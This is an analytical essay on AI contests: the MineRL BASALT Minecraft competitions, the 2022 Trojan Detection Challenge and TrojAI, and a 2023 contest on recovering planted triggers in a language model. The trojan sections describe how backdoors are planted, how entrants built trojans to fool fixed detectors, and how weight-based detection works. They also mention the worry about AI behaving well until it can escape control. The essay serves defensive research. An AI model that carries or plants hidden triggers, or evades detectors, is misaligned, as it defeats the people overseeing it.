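The paper gives 11 as the number of teams that beat the baseline, but only eight of the 11 teams in its table did. It also gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but GoUp's four task scores in the table add up to 2.91.

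GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. The team used a fine-tuned VPT model for the walking. To find the targets, it trained image classifiers and object detectors on thousands of demonstration frames that team members had labelled by hand. Scripts controlled what the agent did at the target. To build a house, for example, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors, and used lines in the image to correct its angle.

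UniTeam trained no new network. It used VPT to turn moments from the demonstrations into lists of numbers, so that similar situations had similar numbers. The agent looked up the recorded moment most like its current situation and copied what the human did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps.

Voggite improved the supplied baseline. It ran the demonstrations through VPT once and stored the results, which made training a small network on top much faster. It also gave more weight to rare actions, which directly addressed the waterfall problem. In the thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, team member Ishida (2024) attributes Voggite's third place to splitting each task into stages and using certain actions as the signal to move on. For instance, once the agent had poured the water, it moved on to climbing down and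 taking the picture.

### Why scripts and object detectors won

The judges saw videos but not code, so a scripted house counted for as much as one an agent had learned to build. The tasks were also fixed and known months in advance. A programmer can't easily write a rule for recognising a cave, but can train a detector on a few thousand labelled images. Once the agent is in the right place, the programmer can script the remaining steps.

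Imitation has the most trouble with these steps. According to Milani and colleagues, people take about six and a half minutes to build a house, which is nearly 8,000 frames. An agent trained by imitation has many chances to go wrong in that time, while a script can repeat a long sequence in the right order. GoUp earned 2.32 of its 2.91 points on the waterfall and the house. Its average on the cave and the pen was almost the same as UniTeam's.

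The better baseline may even have helped scripted solutions. Milani and colleagues observed that all the 2022 solutions could get around the Minecraft world, and that they differed mainly in how coherently they acted and whether they could place blocks. Because VPT had given every team a reasonable way to move around, teams could gain points most easily by building things, which was easiest to do with a script.

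Learning from comparisons took much more work. A team had to collect judgements, train a reward model, and use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to improve a large network. The organisers allowed four days on a single Nvidia K80 graphics card to retrain a team's agents for all four tasks.

The tasks may also have favoured scripts. The organisers chose them for qualities that are hard to program, such as beauty, but each task also has a basic part that is much easier to specify, such as making a waterfall at all. When most agents fail at the basic part, judges will mostly be choosing between an agent that made a waterfall and one that didn't. In the judges' detailed answers, GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' but did badly on choosing a good location and taking a good picture. It still won by a wide margin, so the qualities for which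 human feedback would have been most useful hardly affected the ranking.

The house-building script is a narrow fix, since it can't build anything else. The image detectors are less narrow because other researchers could train similar ones for new targets, but someone would have to choose those targets and label the images by hand.

### The research prizes

The organisers expected some conflict between the ranking and their goal. They reserved $5,000 of the $20,000 prize fund for interesting research. According to AIcrowd's *Community Contribution Prize [MineRL BASALT Competition]*, they were willing to reward new negative results. Five advisors each awarded $1,000 after reading descriptions of the methods and watching the agents. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS.

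KAIROS, which had won with scripts in 2021, returned with three of the same members but used no scripts. Instead it extended IQ-Learn, the method obsidian had used the year before. People watched pairs of videos of the agent and chose the better one, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent learned from this reward and the demonstrations together. This was almost exactly what the organisers had asked for, but the team came ninth.

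KABasalt also aimed to learn a reward from human preferences, after a first phase of imitation. Its main contribution was to connect VPT to two existing software libraries, which meant dealing with incompatible interfaces. The organisers had supplied working code for cloning with VPT, so a team that wanted to clone could start on its ideas immediately, while one that wanted to learn from comparisons had to do much of the groundwork first. This is the best evidence from either contest that a baseline can make one line of research less work than another, although it comes from a single team.

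KAIROS scored 0.04 below the baseline and KABasalt 0.06 below. The teams hadn't got any clear benefit from human preferences by the deadline, but differences this small don't show that the preferences made the agents worse.

### Two ways to read the results

The organisers were pleased with both contests. Shah and colleagues conclude that the 2021 contest achieved its main goals, and Milani and colleagues say much the same about 2022. Shah and colleagues count imitation as learning from human feedback, because a demonstration is information about what a person wants. By this definition, the top three teams of 2021 all did the kind of research the contest was for. Their methods were very different, and each team was strongest on a different task.

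A sceptic would reply that the contest could hardly have failed on such a broad definition, since any team that used the supplied demonstrations would qualify. The proposal also made a more demanding prediction, that entrants would have to use and improve existing techniques for learning from human feedback to perform well. GoUp did use human labels and demonstrations, but its large lead came from scripts. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that entrants in contests like theirs can usually rank high without meaningfully following the intent, and they cite KAIROS as a team that followed the intent and ranked low.

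The runners-up support the organisers' case, although the sceptic is right about the first places. Obsidian and UniTeam each came second with a general method that learned from demonstrations or searched them, without scripts for particular tasks. The organisers' case is weakest on comparisons and live feedback, for which they had set aside ten hours of paid human time. The teams that worked on these methods either dropped them or scored about the same as the baseline.

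### What changed between the two editions

The tasks stayed the same while the baseline became much stronger, so the two editions are a rough natural experiment. But many other things also changed.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Cloning from scratch | Cloning on top of VPT |
| Demonstrations | 40 to 80 per task | Over 600 hours in total |
| Stated goal | Learning from human feedback | Fine-tuning from human feedback |
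| Controls | Simplified | Human keyboard and mouse |
| Research awards | One, for creativity | Five of $1,000 each |
| Judges | Small pool of contractors | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Comparisons ending in a draw | About 80% | 28% to 44%, depending on the task |
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |

AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* also announced an extra $100,000 for especially surprising results, and the organisers added an introductory task with an ordinary reward function. They think this task accounts for part of the rise in submissions. About as many entries beat the lowest scores as in 2021, so they suspect most of the additional teams were less experienced.

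The top three teams in 2022 all built on VPT, the supplied pretrained model. In 2021, the team obsidian borrowed its simplified set of actions from a supplied baseline, but there is no sign that any of the top three extended the cloning code. This fits the idea that a strong baseline keeps entrants close to it. However, using a pretrained model was the stated goal in 2022. The rules also left entrants few alternatives to VPT, which was exempt from a 30-megabyte limit on their own data and public models.

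The entries that stayed close to VPT still differed from one another. GoUp used it to walk, UniTeam to compare situations, and voggite to train a better clone. VPT may have left room for this variety because a pretrained model is more like a general component than a finished solution. The same kind of entry, a mixture of learned recognition and scripted building, came first in both years despite the change of baseline.

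UniTeam's later work shows that the 2022 baseline started from a good model, VPT, but that cloning was not the best way to use it, at least for finding caves. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) compared the team's search method with three sizes of fine-tuned VPT on the cave task. The search succeeded in 43% of attempts and the fine-tuned models in 24% to 33%. The search used only 100 demonstrations and took 32 minutes to set up, while fine-tuning took 108 to 212 minutes. The team had been more cautious a year earlier, when *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) described the performance of their search as comparable to that of trained models.

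### The organisers' advice on baselines

Both retrospective papers recommend supplying more baselines, but for different reasons. After the first contest, Shah and colleagues wanted to make it easier to take part. They added that teams modifying a baseline would produce more varied solutions if they had several to choose from, which assumes that many teams will work this way. After the second, Milani and colleagues recommended a diverse set of baselines to encourage creative entries that stay closer to the contest's intent. Entrants would then have examples of what the organisers were looking for, as well as working code to refine.

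KABasalt's difficulties support this advice. If the kit had included a working example of learning from comparisons, even one with a poor score, other teams might have tried to improve it. But neither contest tested the idea. The 2022 organisers based their baselines on VPT and behavioural cloning, so no edition had a varied set of baselines to compare with the others. More baselines also wouldn't have changed the ranking rule, so a scripted house would still have won.

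### What became of the tasks and methods

In 2023, the organisers turned the contest into a permanent benchmark. They released nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks and more than 3,000 human judgements of agents, so that researchers could compare a new agent with 17 earlier ones, including two human players. The example code again trains a clone on top of VPT. Milani and colleagues say that a successful imitation entry from 2022 inspired it, and they link to voggite's code, so the third-placed entry in that contest seems to have shaped the next baseline. The benchmark's five rules require human judges and forbid changes to the game, but they don't forbid scripts.

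*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative later test. Its agent, Mirror, uses a video model that takes the footage of the game so far and generates a video of what a skilled player would do next. A second part predicts which key presses would make that happen. It learns by trying to follow the generated video and training on what its key presses actually do, so Mirror needs no recorded key presses and no reward. When the organisers launched BASALT in 2021, they sketched a similar agent as something entrants might try.

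Ryu and colleagues trained the video model on recordings from VPT's dataset and on the BASALT demonstrations, then let the agent practise for five hours of game time. They compared the agent with entries from 2022 and with newer Minecraft agents.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without recorded key presses | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded key presses | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
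| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of four newer agents | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Mirror nearly matches humans at finding caves, and Ryu and colleagues believe it is the first agent to make waterfalls without scripted actions. It learns from human demonstrations, so it is the kind of result the organisers wanted under their broad definition, although no human compares its attempts or corrects it. Four years after the contest, no learned method had built a pen or a house, and GoUp's scripts were still the only approach that had.

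Success rates don't measure how good the results are. GoUp's 91% for houses is close to the humans' 100%, but the judges in 2022 gave its houses 1.11 and the humans' about 2.3. Each agent's percentage also probably comes from only 11 attempts, since all of them are multiples of one eleventh and the benchmark lists 11 test worlds for each task. If so, Mirror's lead over UniTeam on caves without recorded key presses amounts to two attempts.

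## Why did simple weight statistics win the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge?

Simple weight statistics won because entrants had hundreds of labelled examples of each kind of network they had to classify, and the trojans left traces in the weights. None of the supplied baselines read the weights directly. The contest took place at NeurIPS 2022 and had a $50,000 prize fund. Unlike in the Minecraft contests, a program could score the entries, and the winners came close to the maximum score on most tasks.

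### The question and the tracks

An attacker plants a trojan by training a network to behave normally on ordinary inputs but give an output the attacker chose, called the target label, whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a network might read road signs correctly but call a stop sign a speed limit sign when it has a certain patch of black and white squares on it. Testing the network on ordinary pictures won't reveal the trojan because they don't contain the trigger, and the tester doesn't know what trigger to add.

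In their retrospective, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), the organisers Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they wanted to know whether trojans are easy or hard to detect in principle. Detectors often scored above 90% on existing trojans, but theorists had recently shown that in simple cases an attacker can plant one that is practically undetectable. On the competition website, the organisers also connected their question to a longer-term worry that a future AI system might behave well until it had enough power to escape human control. They considered trojans the closest existing analogue. They added that a really good understanding of detection would probably require some understanding of what goes on inside a network.

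In the detection track, entrants received 1,000 networks labelled as clean or trojaned and had to score 1,000 others. Each network classified images from one of four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and GTSRB (German road signs). Half the networks had a trojan. Half of the triggers were small patches, and the rest were patterns blended into the whole image. The organisers ranked entries by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

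In two other tracks, every network had a trojan and entrants had to describe it. They predicted the target label in one track and the location and shape of the trigger patch in the other. The organisers scored the patch predictions by "intersection over union", the area that the predicted and true patches share divided by the total area they cover. Two patches of equal size that overlap by half score 33%. Entrants played the attacker in an evasion track, and a final round tested detectors on trojans from that track. All the networks were image classifiers, though the organisers moved to language models for a 2023 edition.

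### Three baselines, one of them in the kit

According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, the organisers chose three well-known detectors as baselines because each took a distinct approach. For each possible label, Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that makes the network choose that label, and it treats a label as suspicious if the change needed is unusually small. ABS (artificial brain stimulation) looks for neurons that react abnormally to artificial disturbances. MNTD learns from labelled networks. It runs a set of learned test inputs through each one and trains a small classifier to tell from the outputs whether the network has a trojan.

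*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, NeurIPS's announcement of the contest, promised code and evaluations for three baseline detectors as a starting point. The starter kit contained data loaders, tools for checking results, and code for only one of the detectors, MNTD, which was also the only baseline on the validation leaderboard. Near the end of the main round, amsqr (2022) asked in *Baseline scores* whether anyone had tried the others. The organiser mmazeika (2022) replied in *Primary Round Concluded* that his team had rewritten Neural Cleanse for a different software library and adapted ABS to the contest's networks, but hadn't yet asked the original authors to check the results. Both scores were still missing when the organisers posted *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule*.

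Throughout the main round, entrants had one supplied method and one score to beat. At least one entrant, ildefons (2022, *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*), submitted the method unchanged and got a lower score than the organisers had with the same code. This was because the kit's example held back 20% of the networks for checking, while the organisers had trained on all of them.

### The results

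Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made submissions. The table gives AUROC for detection and the final round, accuracy for the target label, and intersection over union for the trigger's location.

| Track | First | Second | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Exness, 99.98% | QCRI, 99.96% | 73.7% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Target label | HRI, 98.6% | PurdueRutgers, 96.2% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
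| Trigger location | HRI, 28.4% | PurdueRutgers, 28.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% | Not used |
| Final round | Di Tang, 100% | IUB, 100% | 60.3% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

The detection test had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Exness put about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order, and Neural Cleanse about 66,000. MNTD, the only method in the starter kit, scored lowest of all the baselines on the target label and the trigger's location, so the score entrants could see was easier to beat than that of the best baseline in the retrospective.

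The results for locating triggers were much worse than the others. Mazeika and colleagues trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, but they warn that a perfect score may still be impossible because an attacker who plants one trigger can accidentally create more. Exness, which was almost perfect at detecting trojans, scored only 11.1% at locating their triggers. A team could therefore be nearly certain that a network had a trojan while having little idea what its trigger looked like, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped that good detection would require understanding the network.

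### Strong in the literature, weak on the task

Mazeika and colleagues call their baselines strong, which was fair for the trojans in earlier papers. For the evasion track, they tested a set of fixed detectors, including MNTD. The best AUROC was 94.1% on digit classifiers with ordinary trojans and 73.9% on trojans that the organisers had designed to be harder to find.

The organisers used this harder kind of trojan throughout the contest. They made each trojaned network from a clean one, training it to stay similar to the clean network and to respond only to the exact trigger. Before the contest, they checked that the baselines did much worse on these networks. This made sense for a contest about well-hidden trojans, but it meant that the baselines were bound to do badly, so a large margin over them is weak evidence of progress.

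The baselines may have failed because of how they work. Neural Cleanse looks for small changes to the input, but half the triggers covered the whole image. A trojan that responds only to the exact trigger is also harder for any search to find. MNTD compares outputs, and the organisers' training made the trojaned networks more like clean ones. These explanations are plausible, but the contest results can't distinguish between them.

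Better trigger-search methods than Neural Cleanse (2019) were already available. PurdueRutgers combined two of them, K-Arm (2021) and PixelBackdoor (2022). The combination got 96.2% of target labels right, against 55.7% for Neural Cleanse, and nearly matched the winner at locating the trigger. The team probably adapted and tuned both methods for the contest, so the difference may not come entirely from using newer methods. Still, Neural Cleanse was a weak baseline for this task, however well it did in earlier papers, because a combination of known methods could beat it by 40 points.

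Researchers had also looked for trojans in weights before the challenge. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues proposed that a trojan makes the weights for its target label stand out in the network's last layer, and they used a standard test for a single outlier to detect this. They tried the method on more than 700 networks and reported 100% detection on datasets that trojan researchers commonly use. The method might have failed on trojaned networks trained to resemble clean ones. But if it had been included as a fourth baseline, entrants would have known from the start whether the weights were worth examining.

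The contest also lacked a simple reference method. Bajcsy and Majurski (2021) had argued in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* that the field needed one that was generally applicable and better than chance. Their own method repeatedly removes some of a network's filters (the small pattern detectors in its layers), measures the network's accuracy after each removal, and uses linear regression to predict from these accuracies whether the network has a trojan. It classified about 70% of networks correctly in one earlier contest round and 82% in another, where guessing would get 50%. If the challenge had included a comparably simple method based on weights, the winning result might have looked less surprising.

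The baselines' scores were also unstable. The organisers had to replace the validation networks in July, and mmazeika (2022) reported in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* that MNTD's AUROC was 9 points lower on the new set. He suspected random variation in the trojans. Neural Cleanse beat MNTD by about 10 points in the final detection results, so a different draw of networks could have made their scores equal, but it couldn't plausibly have removed the winners' 26-point lead.

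### How the winners used the weights

The team consisted of three employees of Exness, a trading company. In Exness's *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), team member Pavel Pleskov recalls that they began by reading papers and discussing hypotheses, and that the company gave them one day a week for the contest. Their first idea put them ahead on the leaderboard. Each time rivals caught up, the team found another approach, and it ended with three.

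Their experience fits the earlier illustration, in which a weak baseline favours new approaches if the contest is long enough to develop them. The main round lasted three months, and a team that abandoned MNTD lost very little. But this is one successful team's account on a recruitment page, and Mazeika and colleagues don't count how many of the 70 teams built on the kit's method. They do note that many teams searched for triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, so the supplied code evidently didn't keep everyone close to MNTD.

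The winning team, Exness, computed a few summary statistics of the weights in each layer, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regression models on these lists to tell clean networks from trojaned ones. A network can have millions of weights, far too many to learn from directly with 1,000 examples, and the statistics reduce them to a manageable number. Mazeika and colleagues report that this worked well for the digits and both sets of photographs. They don't mention the road signs, and they say most winning teams used different methods for different collections. Exness also searched for triggers, so the weight statistics may not fully explain its win.

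Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether the size of a network's weights reveals a trojan, using networks from TrojAI, a US government programme on trojan detection. A standard learning algorithm given the size of the weights in each layer separately classified 64% of unseen networks correctly. A detector based on the average size of the weights did no better than chance, although a trojaned network might be expected to need larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. Huster and colleagues have no strong explanation for why these particular features work.

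Their own detector goes further and uses the weights themselves. It puts all of a network's weights into one long list T and estimates the probability that the network has a trojan:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(W·T + b))

W contains one coefficient for each weight, and b is a constant. Training sets both so that p is high for the trojaned examples and low for the clean ones. This is logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary between two groups of points. To limit the number of weights, Huster and colleagues select the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups. From these, they keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC, when each is used alone, is furthest from 50% in either direction.

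For the challenge's networks, Huster and colleagues also had to deal with the order of the neurons. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Networks that start from different random weights end up with their neurons in different orders, so the 500th weight in one network doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. To make the networks comparable, they sorted the weights in each block from smallest to largest. The 500th value in a block of 1,000 is then roughly the median in every network, so the classifier can compare that value across networks.

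They tested this on the challenge's networks. They had labels only for the training set, so they repeatedly held out a tenth of it for testing.

| Networks | AUROC, original order | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 54% | 87% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 71% | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 100% | 100% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 44% | 90% |

A mean or a maximum doesn't depend on the order of the weights either. This probably explains much of Exness's success with such simple features, although Huster and colleagues didn't study Exness's entry. Their own detector did clearly worse than the contest's best entries on digits and road signs, so sorted weights and a flat boundary don't fully explain the winners' results.

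### Why labelled networks matter

A classifier of this kind can use any difference between the two groups of networks that is consistent enough to show up across many examples. The organisers supplied 250 labelled networks for each image collection, and the test networks came from the same process. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 labelled networks. In a TrojAI round on language models, they had only about 23 for each classifier, and many did poorly. When they added more networks from the same source, the average AUROC rose to 77%.

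Someone who downloads a single suspicious model from the internet rarely has 50 similar ones with correct labels. They could train their own examples, but they would have to guess how the attacker planted the trojan. The contest rules also let entrants use statistics of the whole test set, for instance by grouping similar networks, which is impossible with only one network to check.

The organisers knew this mattered, because they offered an award for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes*, that award was $500, while first place in the detection track won $10,000. A team that wanted money therefore had good reason to use all the labels.

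The classifier may also learn a difference that has little to do with trojans. The organisers replaced the validation networks in July because an entrant had found a loophole in them. They then banned features that were "clearly loopholes", such as a counter of how many batches of data a network has processed. They allowed anything derived from the trained weights, so the eventual winning method was within the rules. But weights also depend on how a network was trained and for how long. The trojaned networks had gone through an extra stage of training, and unless the clean ones had a matching stage, some of the signal could have come from that.

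### Fooling fixed detectors

In the evasion track, entrants submitted 200 digit classifiers with trojans that met the organisers' specifications, including triggers that worked at least 97% of the time. A server ran three fixed detectors on them and recorded the highest AUROC, which entrants tried to minimise. The organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans scored 73.9%, while the top three entries scored 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%. Against these entries, the MNTD detector did no better than chance even though the server had trained it on the same networks it was tested on, which Mazeika and colleagues believe had never happened before.

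The metric was flawed because it kept rewarding entrants as detectors' AUROC fell below 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 30% is still informative, since reversing its scores gives 70%. Entrants therefore had an incentive to make two of the detectors reliably wrong, whereas a real attacker would want them to be uninformative. Mazeika and colleagues say that after they corrected for this flaw, the winning trojans were still harder to detect than their own.

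For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers and put trojans in half of them using the method of NJUST, which came second in the evasion track. They provided no labelled examples because they wanted to see how existing detectors coped with a change in the trojans (mmazeika, 2022, *Final Round Dataset*). Two of the three baselines did slightly worse than chance, but Di Tang and the team IUB both reached an AUROC of 100%, and Exness reached 99.7%. IUB's detector read the weights directly, using a type of network normally used to classify time series.

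NJUST's method fooled the detectors that determined its score but not the new ones. This is the contest's clearest case of supplied methods steering the work, because the organisers had made beating those detectors the whole task. The weight-based detectors also worked on trojans planted by a new method, which gives some reassurance that they hadn't merely learned the quirks of the organisers' method.

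Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan can evade every existing detector and still be easy for a new one to detect. They add that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large trace in the weights, which would be good news for defenders. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure because nobody in the contest had a chance to design trojans against the winning detectors. The final round also used only small digit classifiers with the same range of triggers as before. The contest showed that hidden behaviour is easy to detect when the defender has plenty of labelled examples and the attacker prepared for a different detector.

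### A longer test of the same idea

TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019, provides a much broader test. Teams submitted detectors to a server that ran them on hidden sets of networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes 26 rounds on image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors, among others. Teams from Purdue and Indiana University were already submitting detectors in 2020, so some of the people who did well in the 2022 challenge had years of experience with the problem and little need for a starter kit.

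Huster and colleagues entered the same linear method in six of these rounds. Their rivals generally tailored their methods to each round.

| Round | Task of the networks | Linear method, AUROC | Best other method, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 96% | 96% |
| 11 | Classifying images | 99% | 96% |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 52% | 93% |
| 14 | Playing simulated games | 100% | 100% |
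| 15 | Answering questions | 97% | 99% |
| 16 | Playing simulated games | 89% | 100% |

These results show that reading the weights works beyond the 2022 challenge, but the method depends on the training and test networks having similar triggers. In Round 13, the organisers, deliberately or not, gave teams training networks with different triggers from the test networks, and the linear method fell almost to chance. The one method that did well, from Purdue, searched for triggers, the same basic strategy as Neural Cleanse.

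 A search of this kind examines each network separately, so it suffers less when the labelled examples are unrepresentative.

Weight analysis can still work when the trigger changes. In a smaller experiment, Huster and colleagues trained their detector on networks with one type of trigger and tested it on networks with another. With sorted weights, its AUROC was between 83% and 100%. However, the networks were small image classifiers, and the two sets differed only in trigger type.

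Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a good reference set, and that a trojan's traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. They explain that a larger model has more room to hide a trojan, and that compressing a model can change its weights in ways that imitate or conceal one. They consider trigger searches arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew, but these searches require a lot of computation and rely on the trigger being small and consistent. The traditional versions of both approaches failed on large language models, whose security Reese and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

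### Detectors that suited one round

The programme's evaluators also tested whether teams had fitted their detectors too closely to one contest. They ran detectors from each of three successive image rounds on the networks from the other two. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's second-round detectors did well on their own round, badly on the third, though slightly better than most, and poorly on the fourth.

 

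By the fourth round, some of the same team's detectors did well on the second and fourth rounds and reasonably well on the third. Others didn't improve in this way. A team from the research institute SRI did well on the fourth round, but its detectors worked poorly on the earlier two.

The evaluators then compared each detector's results on the training networks with its results on two hidden sets. Several early entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training networks and poorly on both hidden sets, as happens when a detector memorises its examples. The team's next entry did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to pass the programme's threshold for beating the round. The evaluators found no sign that teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions. Fresh test data had prevented that, but teams could still specialise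 in the kind of network each round contained.

Reese and colleagues conclude that teams tuned their detectors heavily for each round, which limited how well the early ones generalised. Many detectors still worked when the architecture or source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the length of training. This strengthens the suspicion that a classifier trained on labelled networks partly learns to recognise how those networks were trained.

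The evaluators also noticed that once a team had reached a round's threshold, it tended to move on to more experimental methods, which usually scored worse. The threshold worked like a baseline to beat, and teams seem to have tuned until they reached it and explored afterwards. But TrojAI paid its teams to do research over several years, and entrants competing for a prize have less reason to explore once they are ahead.

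### Trojans that work only some of the time

Most contests use trojans that respond to their trigger almost every time. An attacker might accept a less reliable trojan, such as when many people use the model and the trigger has many chances to work. A less reliable trojan could also leave fainter traces. TrojAI's evaluators tested this with networks they had trained for two rounds of the contest but left out because the trojans weren't reliable enough.

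The first of these rounds used models that answer questions about a text. To qualify for the original test, a trojan had to score above 75% on a measure of how well it produced the attacker's chosen answer. The evaluators ran every submitted detector on weaker trojans, most of which scored between 10% and 40%, and the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than 5 points. Detectors that had done best on reliable trojans didn't lose noticeably more than the others, so there was little sign that teams had fitted their methods to reliable trojans.

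The second round used large language models, and four teams had detectors with a perfect AUROC on the original test. The evaluators ran these four on 12 trojaned models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to about 50%, roughly the level of guessing. With so few trojaned models, luck could easily move an AUROC by 10 points, but it can't explain a drop that large. A perfect score on the original test therefore didn't show which detectors would fail on less reliable trojans.

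## What did the 2023 trojan contest reward when its baselines did no better than guessing?

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge mostly rewarded teams for making a language model produce outputs they already knew. Teams were asked to recover the triggers the organisers had planted in the model, and none succeeded. The best entry's guesses were hardly closer to the planted triggers than random sentences, yet its final score was about seven times those of the supplied baselines.

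### A thousand triggers for a hundred outputs

According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the contest aimed to improve methods for finding hidden functions in large language models, and the organisers would supply established baselines as a starting point. A separate track on getting harmful answers out of safety-trained models had its own rules and scores.

In the 2022 edition, entrants mainly had to decide which networks had a trojan. In 2023, entrants received a single language model and knew that it contained 1,000 trojans. The organisers had trained it to respond to certain harmless-looking sentences, called triggers, with a harmful output, such as a damaging computer command. There were 100 of these outputs, called targets, each with ten triggers. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to recover the 800 triggers for the other 80, with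 20 guesses for each target.

The contest had one track for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and another for a model with 6.9 billion. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward, 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one. Entrants developed their methods for three months, then had five days and five submissions to apply them to new models with new triggers and targets.

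Entrants had more help than a real defender would. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), members of the team Confirm Labs point out that a defender who receives a model from a competent attacker won't have the list of bad outputs, examples of the triggers or a copy of the model from before the attack. Confirm Labs had all three and came first with the smaller model and second with the larger one.

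A defender might want the planted trigger itself, because a phrase that produces the same output by accident wouldn't show where the trigger came from. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, the entrant Anshuman Suri suggests that knowing the exact trigger could help someone trace it to its source, such as a poisoned web page, and block that source from future training.

### Two measures, averaged

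The organisers scored each entry on recall, which is how closely its guesses resembled the planted triggers, and on REASR ("reverse-engineered attack success rate"), which is whether its guesses made the model produce the targets. "Elicitation score" is a better description of REASR.

Both measures use BLEU, a standard way to compare two texts. It counts how many words and short sequences of words they share, with a penalty if the text being tested is too short. Identical texts score 1. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formulas. For one target,

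recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y)

Here Y is the set of ten planted triggers. For each planted trigger y, the scoring program finds the most similar guess x, and recall is the average of these ten similarities. The elicitation score is

REASR = (1/N) Σ BLEU(G, T)

where G is what the model writes after a proposed trigger, T is the target, and N is the number of cases tested. The scoring program averaged recall over all the targets, and the final score was halfway between recall and REASR.

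In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026), one of the entrants, warns against interpreting this kind of recall as a detection rate. A team with a recall of 0.167 could have found none of the triggers, rather than 16.7% of them, because two unrelated English sentences often share a few words, and each planted trigger had 20 guesses that might match it by luck.

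### Where the points came from

The table combines results from both works. All the named methods repeatedly alter a piece of text to make the model more likely to produce the target.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | About 0.14 | Not reported | At least 0.07 |
| PEZ (supplied) | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
| GBDA (supplied) | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| UAT (supplied) | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
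| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.218 |
| GCG, best entry | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.577 |

The random sentences came from a distribution similar to that of the known triggers. All three supplied baselines had lower recall than these sentences, probably because their searches tend to produce strings of odd fragments that share few phrases with ordinary English.

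The final score was the average of recall and elicitation. Raising elicitation from PEZ's 0.052 to the best entry's 0.987 therefore adds about 0.47 to the final score, roughly 35 times the 0.014 gained by raising recall from the random level of 0.14 to 0.167. ARCA had the lowest recall in the table but more than twice the final score of any supplied baseline, because it was better at producing the targets.

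Even the small gain in recall may not be real. Maloyan's thesis puts recall for random sentences at 14%, but Straznickas and colleagues estimate 14% to 16%, and Maloyan and colleagues give 14% to 17%, a range that includes the best entry's score. Straznickas and colleagues report that no competitor scored above 17% and that none correctly identified the intended triggers.

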